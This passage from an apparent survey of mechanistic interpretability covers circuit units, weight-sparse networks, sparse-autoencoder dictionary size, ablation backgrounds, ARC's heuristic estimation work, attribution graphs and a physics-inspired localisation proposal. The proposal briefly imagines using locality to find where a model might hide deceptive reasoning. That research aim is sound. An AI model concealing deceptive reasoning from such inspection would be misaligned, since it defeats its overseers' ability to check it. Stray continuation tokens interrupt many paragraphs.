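| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of components are consistent but barely specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but barely consistent. Mean ablation and zero ablation led to the same conclusions.

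Component circuits recur across examples and look alike across tasks partly because they include so many of the model's MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of its components is 24. Under EAP-IG, nearly all of those 24 are MLP blocks (23.7 on average for addition). Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so these circuits were bound to overlap. Heads make up more of the circuits in the Llama and Qwen models, but MLP blocks are still heavily overrepresented. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appear in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so it probably matters for almost any input.

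The components that circuits don't share aren't usually task-specific, either. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not another's, accuracy on other tasks usually fell about as much as accuracy on that task. For addition, though, ablating them removed 95% of its accuracy and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

Ablating the neurons that recurred across examples did far more damage than ablating an equal number of random neurons, except on the true-or-false task and the sentence task. But these neurons are only a small part of what the method selects for any one example. A top-10% cut in Gemma-2-2B keeps about 24,000 neurons, many of which presumably have tiny scores, so their ranking could easily change between examples. This could explain some of the low reuse of neurons, but not all of it, because neuron reuse stayed far below component reuse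 at every cut from 1% to 30%.

The choice of attribution method also affects the circuit, and can affect it more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of nodes in both divided by the number in either. Component circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task and model had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

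In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, SAE features mostly behaved like neurons rather than combining the strengths of neurons and components. Their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components. Most of the improvement over neurons came from the addition task, and dictionaries four times as large did not increase reuse. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were smaller, averaging 226 nodes compared with 2,242 for neuron circuits.

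A circuit made of features that recur across examples can leave out the features that determine the answer. In the sentence task, Li and Subramani found 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples, but ablating all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%. Ablating the top 10% of features for each example separately made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that determine the name vary between examples.

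### Sparse circuits of neurons

The poor reuse of neurons seems to conflict with Arora and colleagues' finding that about 200 neurons handle subject-verb agreement in an eight-billion-parameter model, but the experiments differ. Arora and colleagues average the scores over sentences built from one template, then test whether a single set of neurons works for all of them. Li and Subramani found the lowest reuse on tasks like school science questions, which have no such template.

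Measuring neurons before the MLP mixes them together, rather than after, was enough to make the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this helped because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so individual neurons are natural axes for the computation, while the coordinates of the mixed output have no special role.

Their harder test was a question that needs two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method returned 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, and changing any group except "state" altered its top answer. Researchers at Anthropic had found the same groups in a different model, using learned features and the attribution graphs that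 the next section explains. This is some evidence that the broad outline of a mechanism stays the same when the units change. But the 23 neurons were chosen by their descriptions, so the selection may have favoured neurons that fit the expected groups.

### One task, several circuits

After choosing a unit, a researcher still has to decide which examples count as one behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested circuits of heads and MLP blocks on four tasks in three models. They wrote several variants of each task, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, then found a circuit on each variant and measured its faithfulness on the others. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

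The one-way cases may be less serious than they sound, because the circuit for a harder variant could contain the circuit for an easier one. However, some drops in faithfulness were large. One task lists which object is in which box and then asks about a box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for positions far apart also shared fewer connections than circuits for neighbouring positions.

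Rai and colleagues then showed that faithfulness scores do not reveal this. They extracted a single circuit from an equal mix of arithmetic and box questions. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than the circuits found on each task alone. Yet the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, worse than a fully ablated model, and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on arithmetic. Only 28% of the mixed circuit's connections belonged to both of the separate circuits. A researcher who mistook the mixture for one task would have concluded that the model uses one mechanism when it uses two.

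These poor scores across tasks are consistent with the low specificity of components, because two tasks can rely on nearly the same MLP blocks but connect them differently. Li and Subramani removed a task's nodes and measured what broke, while Rai and colleagues kept only a task's connections and measured what still worked.

The extreme answer is a separate circuit for every prompt. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for such circuits. On astronomy questions, EAP-IG, a standard scoring method, needed about 100,000 connections, a quarter of the model's total, to beat a random choice of connections. In one example, the circuit found on a prompt failed to reproduce the model's answer to it, but circuits found on paraphrases of the prompt succeeded. The paper's method, which builds on this observation, recovered about 60% of performance on a general-knowledge question with 1.3% of the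 connections. If scores for single prompts are that noisy, some of the variation between examples in the reuse figures above comes from the scoring, and the model may be more consistent than those figures suggest.

### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues avoided having to choose units in a finished network by training networks that should be easier to take apart. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a few dozen connections per neuron, compared with thousands in an ordinary network. In these sparse networks, a node is as small as the architecture allows, and an edge is a single non-zero weight.

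The networks were tested on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, an automatic search looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform the task with every other node frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

In the simplest task, the network must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quote. A second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where its sign determines which closing quote the network predicts.

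Another circuit judges whether a list sits inside another list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. A long list should dilute that average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the network would miss the second closing bracket on long nested lists. The full network did make this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unnoticed failure, including in other models, is better evidence for an explanation than a faithfulness score.

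Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues have trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They studied only three circuits closely, and chose those because the circuits looked simple. They also trained sparse networks alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two, so that a change to a sparse node carries over to the dense model. This worked well on a task about quotation marks and less well on one about colons.

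When a network has so few weights, researchers can study what each one does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule to describe those places. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On new text, 15.0% of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' networks reliably passed, as did 9.6% in a sparse network trained on children's stories, compared with 1.5% in a dense version of the story network and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Even in the sparse networks, most non-zero weights had no short rule that reliably passed.

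### Features that change with the dictionary

Using a sparse autoencoder also requires choosing the number of features in its dictionary. Researchers once hoped that a large enough dictionary would settle on the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that such features would have to be unique, complete (nothing missing) and atomic (not divisible into smaller units).

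Training gets in the way because it rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish three effects:

- In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small dictionary gives way to several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. A feature for punctuation becomes separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, and no feature for punctuation in general remains.
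- In feature absorption, the broad feature survives with holes in it. Suppose one feature responds to female names and another to "Lily". Representing "Lily" with both takes two active features. If the "Lily" direction also includes the "female name" part, one is enough, so the general feature learns to stay silent on that name.
- In feature composition, independent properties fuse. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, with two active for each object. Nine features such as "blue square" need only one active at a time, so a large dictionary tends to learn the nine.

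Absorption is the most awkward of these for circuit builders, because a feature that looks like "female name" will be missing from the circuit whenever the name is Lily. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in publicly released autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, using features for the first letter of a word. Larger and sparser autoencoders had more absorption.

Leask and colleagues tested whether a feature dictionary is complete by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, both trained on GPT-2 Small. Some of the transplanted features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had lacked something. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and a dictionary of 768 had no similar feature. Other transplanted features made the reconstruction worse until the researchers removed similar ones from the smaller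 dictionary, so these carried information it already had.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It broke the feature for "Einstein" into parts that included scientists, famous people and German. These parts resembled the features of a much smaller dictionary trained directly on GPT-2 Small. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of each feature remained undivided. The results are still evidence against there being one correct dictionary size, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes for each task.

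### Coarse and fine features together

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, learn several sizes at once. Bussmann and colleagues order the features and choose a series of cut-off points, such as 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. For each cut-off m, the first m features have to reconstruct the activation x by themselves:

x̂ₘ = b + f₁(x)v₁ + … + fₘ(x)vₘ.

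Training minimises the sum of the squared errors ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² over all the cut-offs. If "female name" is among the first 2,048 features and "Lily" is not, the smallest dictionary can represent "Lily" only through "female name", so that feature has to stay active on "Lily" even though a more specific one exists further down the list.

On Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 features active per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested autoencoder, compared with 0.49 for a standard one. The standard autoencoder used three features on average to represent a word's first letter, while the nested one used one. The nested autoencoder's reconstruction explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the standard one, and training took about 50% longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested autoencoders may still learn different features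 in separate training runs or at different sparsity settings.

### Is dictionary size a scale?

A series of dictionaries partly resembles a renormalisation flow, with the large dictionary as the microscopic description and the small ones as coarser views of it. A smaller dictionary describes the same activations with fewer variables and loses some detail, such as "make sure". Greenspan and colleagues treat dictionary size as a kind of resolution.

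In a renormalisation flow, each description is derived from the one before. In the Ising chain, for example, removing every other spin twice gives the same couplings as removing three out of every four spins in a single step. Researchers train each standard dictionary separately on the network's activations, so the small one is not derived from the large one, and two successive reductions need not match a single big one. A dictionary also lists directions but not couplings, so the strength with which one feature affects another has to come from a separate analysis, such as a feature circuit. Composition is harder still to fit in, because a coarse variable in physics usually summarises several fine ones, whereas the fine feature "Einstein" is a combination of coarse ones.

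Bussmann and colleagues take the opposite view and call the problems of scaling "artifacts of myopic training objectives". They are largely right about absorption. Its rate fell to about a tenth when they changed the training objective but kept the same model, Gemma-2-2B, so most of the absorption must have come from the dictionaries. Their argument doesn't apply to the missing features. The small dictionary reconstructed activations especially badly on text containing "make sure", and changing the training objective cannot make 768 features enough to capture everything the network represents.

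Shrinking an autoencoder's dictionary seems both to remove real detail and to change how the autoencoder divides up what is left. In the GPT-2 Small dictionaries, reconstruction error fell with every doubling from 768 to 98,304 features, by smaller and smaller amounts but without levelling off, so it gives no sign of a natural dictionary size. Nested dictionaries come closer to a renormalisation flow, because each coarse description is part of the next finer one, but the researcher still chooses the cut-off points by hand. Showing that dictionary size corresponds to a scale in the network would require evidence that later layers treat features alike when a smaller dictionary merges them, which good reconstruction alone can't provide.

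## What should stand in for the rest of the network?

A claim about a circuit, whatever its units, is also a claim about the rest of the network. Marks and colleagues tested their agreement circuits by setting the nodes outside each circuit to average values. They had to keep the residual stream's error nodes because the model broke down without them. A faithfulness score therefore measures the circuit together with its background, meaning the averaged or summarised influence of the rest of the network. A poor background can make a good circuit look bad, and one that contributes too much can make a bad circuit look good.

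### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Take a part of a network whose output is 3 + s, where s is +1 if the subject of the sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular. Both cases are equally common, so the output is 4 half the time and 2 the other half. The three usual kinds of ablation write in different values:

| Ablation | Value written in | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 or 2 |
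| Mean | 3 | 1 |
| Resample | The part's value on another input, chosen at random (4 or 2) | 0 or 2 |

Zero ablation makes the biggest change, but mostly because it removes the constant 3, which carries no information about the sentence. The later layers were trained with a value near 3 and may fail without it, so a large drop in performance doesn't show that the part matters for agreement. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only s, but the part never outputs exactly 3, so the later layers receive a value that never occurred in training. Resampling uses only values that do occur, but half the time it passes on the wrong grammatical number, which can harm performance more than removing that information would.

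Causal scrubbing, a test that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, chooses replacements according to the explanation being tested. The researcher first writes down what information each part is supposed to carry. Each part then takes its value from a random input that matches the present one on that information. If the explanation is that our part carries the subject's number, its value on "The girls" may come from "The parents" but not from "The parent". This swap leaves 3 + s unchanged, so the explanation passes. If the explanation is that the part is irrelevant, its value may come from any input, and the test becomes resample ablation. Causal scrubbing is stricter than a faithfulness score because it also checks the labels on the parts inside the circuit. It still replaces the background with random substitutes and doesn't summarise it.

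### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a later neuron subtracts 3 from our part's output and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The subtraction leaves s, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the neuron outputs 1 or 0, with an average of 0.5. Under mean ablation the subtraction always leaves 0, so the neuron always outputs 0. Resampling gives the correct average because it preserves the variation in the neuron's input as well as the mean.

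Resampling can go wrong when parts are correlated. Suppose two parts outside the circuit output s and −s, where s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a later neuron applies ReLU to their sum. In the real network the sum is always 0. If we resample each part from its own random input, the sum is +2 a quarter of the time and −2 a quarter of the time, so the neuron's average output is 0.5 instead of 0. Mean ablation happens to be exactly right here, and so is resampling both parts from the same input. A background that works in both examples has to record the mean, the variance and the correlations between parts.

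The same is true of the chain of spins. The spin s₂ averages to zero, and replacing it with that average would leave s₁ and s₃ unconnected. Yet decimation gives them a coupling of K′ = 0.22 when K = 0.5, which comes entirely from the fluctuations of s₂. Physicists organise such contributions by cumulants. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean and the second is its variance (or, for two variables, their covariance). The third and higher cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. Keeping only the variance of s₂ gives K′ = K² = 0.25, and adding its fourth cumulant gives K′ = K² − ⅔K⁴ = 0.21, which is closer to the exact value. At K = 1 the same two estimates are 1 and 0.33, and the exact answer is 0.66, so the extra term turns an overestimate into an equally bad underestimate. Adding cumulants reliably helps only when the coupling is weak.

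### The presumption of independence

A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, so nobody can record every correlation. We need a default for the correlations that the background leaves out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes the default that statisticians and number theorists already use informally. If they have no information about how X and Y are related, they estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y, and they revise the estimate if someone later points out a connection.

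Their main example is the number of twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if x and x + 2 were independently prime, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and similar corrections raise the estimate by about 30% in total. Assuming independence for x and x + 1 fails completely, because one of the two is always even. The accuracy of such estimates therefore depends on which connections people have noticed.

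A small logic circuit shows how the repair works. It has three random input bits, and its final gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates does. Each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8. If they were independent, the final gate would output 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the AND gates share an input and tend to agree. Both AND gates output 1 for two of the eight possible inputs, and including this correlation changes the estimate to 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 2/8 = 2/8, which is exact.

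In general, nobody knows how to combine such corrections consistently. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as giving the same answer whatever the order of the arguments, and know of no estimator that has them all. One of their candidates accepts any list of correlations to track, but it often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1. Even an ideal estimator could become less accurate when given a true fact. If A, B and C are each +1 or −1, the default estimate of their sum is 0, and adding the fact that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the first estimate was closer.

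For random neural networks, the quality of the default depends on the activation function. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) shows that a wide random network has nearly independent outputs exactly when its activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero over Gaussian inputs. ReLU averages about 0.40, so it meets this condition only if that average is subtracted.

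### Predicting a network's output from its weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit research group where Christiano and colleagues work, has since turned the idea into a measurable goal. Researchers usually estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that reasoning from the network's structure can always do at least as well with the same amount of computation. The estimator receives an explanation of the structure, which may be as long as the network's own list of weights. Unlike a search for a circuit, this approach gives no part of the network special attention, and the explanation only has to be good enough for an algorithm to use, even if it makes no sense to a person.

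Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested the idea on networks made only of layers of neurons, with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Their method, cumulant propagation, never runs the network. It starts from the cumulants of the inputs, which are simple because the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. It calculates exactly how each weight matrix changes the cumulants, but it has to approximate each ReLU step because it keeps cumulants only up to a chosen order K. With K = 1 it mainly tracks the means, and with K = 2 it adds the covariances.

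In a network with n neurons per layer, the mean squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ, but only if the method gives each neuron's variance special treatment. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 for a width of 256, so its higher powers quickly become negligible. A neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, is about 1, so its powers don't shrink. When Wu and colleagues removed their special treatment of terms that repeat a neuron, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

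At a width of 256, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time the method is often slower than sampling, as Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, because ARC has made no serious attempt to optimise the code. (The method does best on rare outputs, which a later section takes up.)

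The main weakness of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) methods is depth. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that they "break down as the depth grows" and invites others to improve them in a contest that limits how much computation each entry may use. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the entries (jamesrahenry, 2026), covers results on networks with 32 layers. The best weights-only design it describes tracks cumulants to third order and rebuilds the fourth-order ones at each layer from at most four patterns of variation. Its error was 48% lower than that of full fourth-order tracking, with roughly 1/200 of the computation, but still 7.94 times that of sampling with carefully arranged inputs.

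Another contestant tested how well an estimator would do if it were given the true means and covariances at every layer. It would have placed about fifth, with a score of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ (lower is better), ahead of a strong sampling-based entry at 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. So in these random networks, a background of means and covariances contains most of the information needed to estimate the average output. The hard part is calculating that background without small errors building up from layer to layer.

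Trained networks are harder to estimate than random ones because training can make a few particular high-order correlations large, and a method that keeps only low-order cumulants will drop them. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the training was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates missed such correlations. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to solve this by monitoring training, detecting structure as it enters the network and passing it to the estimator as advice about what to track. In 2025, ARC made only partial progress on a very simple case, networks with one wide hidden layer where training changes only the output weights.

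ARC had hoped that reasoning from structure could always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports estimators that achieve this speedup on several problems, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The weaker matching sampling principle, that such reasoning can always at least match sampling, remains an open conjecture.

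### A background for a single prompt

Attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), avoid statistics by using a background that is exact but holds for only one prompt. They rely on a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts an MLP's output from its input through a small number of features. A transcoder therefore imitates a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a single activation. In the cross-layer version, each feature helps predict the MLP output of its own layer and every later layer.

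Putting the transcoder's predictions in place of all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model that only approximates the original. To make it exact for one prompt, the researcher does the following:

1. Record the difference between each real MLP output and its prediction, and add it back as a constant. These constants are the error nodes.
2. Freeze the attention patterns, which set how strongly each head draws on each token, at their values for the prompt.
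3. Freeze the scaling factors in the normalisation steps in the same way.

The model now reproduces the original output exactly, and everything between one feature and the next is linear. The direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight, so a researcher can split the input to any feature exactly into contributions from its sources. These contributions are the edges of the graph, and the researcher prunes the weak ones.

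The constants that make the graph exact also limit what it can explain. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show what a head moved from one token to another but not why it attended to that token. It shows the effects of error nodes but not where the errors come from. And since all these constants belong to one prompt, the graph might not describe what the model does on another.

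*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an idea of how much the error nodes hold. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on the language model GPT-2 Small, with 589,824 features, about 79 of them active at a time. Without the error nodes, the replacement model picked the same next token as the original about 59% of the time. In the remaining cases, what the features missed was enough to change the prediction. Goodfire describes the result as consistent with Anthropic's.

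Goodfire then built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the model should predict a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons in GPT-2 Small that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. The graph contained features that favour larger numbers, but several hardly depended on the starting year. One would promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Another feature was active only for starting years between 1706 and 1714 and favoured endings from about 10 to 30. Goodfire suspects that similar features handle other ranges. If so, a graph for 1711 covers only part of a mechanism that can be seen more completely in the neurons, and a researcher would need many prompts to see the rest.

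### What the error terms contain

Treating the error as a constant is worrying partly because the error has structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied sparse autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear function that predicts the error from the original activation. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder, and about half in typical cases. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70–95% of its variance explained.

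*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), ARC's follow-up to its work on the presumption of independence, argues that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. That principle concerns mathematical estimates, but it is a sensible standard here too, and sparse autoencoders clearly fail it because the remainder they leave has so much structure.

Engels and colleagues split the autoencoders' error into a part that a linear function can predict and a nonlinear part that it can't. With the number of active features held fixed, larger dictionaries shrank the linear part. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers, across dictionary sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, and fell somewhat in the other layers. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If this pattern continues, making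 the dictionary bigger will never remove all of the error, because some of it doesn't consist of features that a larger dictionary would include.

To check that the split was meaningful, Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part. These left 59% of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear part and 54% in the linear part, and the features from the nonlinear part were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest. Both parts matter to the model, since restoring either one reduced the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

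An error's effect depends on its direction as well as its size. Engels and colleagues recount an earlier finding that autoencoder errors harm a model's predictions more than random vectors of the same length. Later work found no such gap when the comparison vector pointed along the difference between two real activations, as the change made by resampling does. Networks seem to be more sensitive to changes in the directions in which their activations normally vary, so random noise disturbs them too little to stand in for what a circuit leaves out.

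Some researchers have become less hopeful of explaining the whole remainder. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that complete accounts of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a similar change in his team, towards tasks that researchers can test on today's models. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a dense channel, a small set of always-active directions, to the autoencoder alongside the sparse features. This channel could capture some of the linear error without anyone having to interpret it.

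## Can a behaviour be split into local circuits plus an averaged background?

A researcher might be able to show that the rest of the network affects a circuit's behaviour only through a few summary numbers, even if nobody can explain everything in it. In *Statistical localization in disordered systems, and dreaming of more realistic interpretability endpoints*, Dmitry Vaintrob proposes aiming for a theorem of this kind.

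The proposal responds to a view that Vaintrob attributes to some enthusiasts for interpretability and some sceptics: that interpretability can only make AI safe by proving mathematically, down to the last detail, that a model's behaviour is safe. Vaintrob replies that nobody asks a bridge inspector to model every particle in a bridge. In many very complicated physical systems, what happens near one point barely depends on the details far away.

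### Screening and localisation

In the chain of spins, the simplest example, holding one spin up changes the average of the spin r places along from zero to (tanh K)ʳ. Ten places away, that is 0.0004 when K = 0.5 and 0.07 when K = 1. A physicist studying one spin in the chain with K = 0.5 can therefore ignore a change ten places away. The slogan for this property is "local perturbations perturb locally", and mathematicians have proved versions of it for quantum systems in which any disturbance of the lowest-energy state takes at least a fixed amount of energy.

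Sometimes distant parts matter but can be summarised. Suppose weak magnetic fields act on all the spins to the right of s₁. Adding up the weights of all the arrangements of those spins gives one total, A₊, if s₁ is up and another, A₋, if it is down. With h = ½ ln(A₊/A₋), both totals equal the same constant times e^(hs₁), so the spins to the right act on s₁ exactly like a single magnetic field of strength h. Vaintrob uses "screening" for the general situation where distant details either drop out or combine into a smooth field with a controllable effect. On a square grid, a distant region acts on many spins at once, so one number is not enough to summarise it.

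Vaintrob's main example is Anderson localisation, which Philip Anderson discovered in 1958. In a perfect crystal, an electron spreads as a wave through the whole material. Impurity atoms give each site a different, random energy, which makes it harder for the electron to move between sites. If each site's energy differs from the electron's by ten times the strength of the link between neighbouring sites, the wave becomes about ten times weaker with each site, so five sites away it is about a hundred-thousandth as strong. Anderson showed that with enough disorder the electron stays near its starting point permanently, even though some distant site will happen to have almost the same energy. Disorder therefore makes the material easier to describe near any one point, although the material as a whole becomes harder to describe.

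Physicists usually use "screening" more narrowly, to mean that mobile charges gather around an impurity and cancel its electric field at a distance. Localised electrons can't move far, so they screen poorly, and localisation and screening tend to oppose each other. Vaintrob warns that the post is "half fever dream", written without a careful reading of the physics, and probably wrong in places. The proposal only needs distant details to matter little, which is true of both localisation and screening.

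### The hope for text completions

A neural network has no obvious distances, so the analogy needs something to stand in for the material. Vaintrob borrows a picture from field theory in which the network's architecture is empty space and each piece of data is a particle added to it. A large body of text would then be a disordered material, with regular patterns at several scales and randomness in between. The theorem's assumptions would be about the text and not the model's internals, where a safety researcher fears something might be hidden. That is attractive because nobody would have to assume that a model is well behaved in order to prove it. But Vaintrob does not state the assumptions precisely, and somebody would have to check that real text satisfies them.

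Under the theorem, a model would complete a given sentence in the same way as similar ones, up to a small correction of provably low complexity. Each completion could be split into several local circuits at a few different scales, with everything else treated as background. Vaintrob thinks this would show safety researchers where to look for deception, since the smallest interactions are too simple to express the reasoning that deception requires. This would only help if the theorem also limited what many simple interactions can do together.

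Vaintrob takes the diagrams that Marks and colleagues drew for subject-verb agreement as a guide to how complicated such circuits might be, and thinks they look like the diagrams physicists draw before renormalisation. *Renormalization Redux*, a post by Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan, explains the comparison. When two particles collide, any number of intermediate interactions can lead to the same result, and physicists sum over all of them to make a prediction. A network's input likewise reaches its output along many paths, some reinforcing one another and some cancelling.

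Suppose, with invented numbers, that three paths carry the subject's number to the verb with strengths 2.0, 0.5 and −0.4. A circuit search with a threshold of 1 keeps only the first path and leaves its strength at 2.0. Renormalisation would also keep one path, but would set its strength to 2.1, the total of all three. Another 200 paths with a strength of 0.01 each would raise that total to 4.1, and the threshold would still discard them all. Discarding many weak paths in this way could explain why the 86-node agreement circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Absorbing weak paths into the remaining one works only if they respond to the same thing, and a weak path that carries different information needs its own variable.

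A field theorist who read *Renormalization Redux* objected that it never names a regulator, a device that removes unwanted detail from a calculation. A common regulator is a cutoff that ignores all interactions above a certain energy. A physicist must introduce a regulator before renormalising, which means adjusting the couplings until the answers no longer depend on the cutoff. The authors replied that on a lattice the rule for grouping spins does the same job, and that physicists have a lot of freedom in choosing the rule. They said they had at least two candidate cutoffs for a network, one from its depth and width and another from its data, but did not yet know how the two fit together. Another reader doubted that a network's weights could determine what counts as noise. A model may go off on a tangent and return, which changes many of its predictions without affecting anything the user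 cares about.

A third reader imagined having a stream of chemical measurements from every tiny cube of a tiger's body, with the positions of the cubes shuffled. The reader asked whether a physicist's methods could find the tiger's organs or only describe its overall temperature and composition. Vaintrob answered that physicists have not done this kind of analysis with tigers but have done it with semiconductors. The regular crystal provides a background, and near a particular electron, a physicist treats the few closest impurities individually and averages over the distant ones as noise. Vaintrob hopes to explain a network's behaviour in the same way, with "a few messy discrete local circuits" and a renormalised background for all the others.

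Vaintrob also suggests a modest first step. Researchers with an interpretation built from features usually measure the size of the remainder, the part the features don't capture. They could instead model it as Gaussian noise with the right correlations. This would at least show how much those correlations explain, but it would miss any structure in the remainder that doesn't show up in correlations between pairs of variables.

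This is not yet a theory of language models. Near the end of the localisation post, Vaintrob says "I don't actually believe in this model" and explains that its purpose is to show that such languages exist. Physicists have ways to reduce very complicated behaviour to local interactions against a background, but these may not fit trained networks. The later work examines whether they do in much simpler networks.

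### One neuron and its background

Vaintrob and Greenspan (2026), in *Mean field sequence*, develop a more concrete version, in which the foreground is a single neuron and the background is the rest of the network. They compare the neuron to a bakery in a large economy. The economy affects whether the bakery survives, but one bakery closing barely affects the economy, which is made up of bakeries and other businesses like them. The method assumes that the background determines how each small part behaves, at least statistically, and that the background is the sum of the small parts. Together, these two assumptions often determine both the background and the behaviour of the parts. Physicists call this the cavity method, after a calculation for disordered magnets that removes one spin and works out the field in the cavity it leaves.

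Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, whose output is an average:

f(x) = (1/N) [a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nφ(w_N·x)].

Here w is a neuron's input weights, φ is its nonlinear function and a is the weight on its output. The target is a function y(x), and the loss L is the average of (f(x) − y(x))² over the inputs. The theory is simplest for Bayesian learning, which makes networks more likely the better they fit the data, instead of following training step by step. The prior is the distribution of random weights before any data. After learning, a network's probability is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−NβL), where β sets how strongly the data count.

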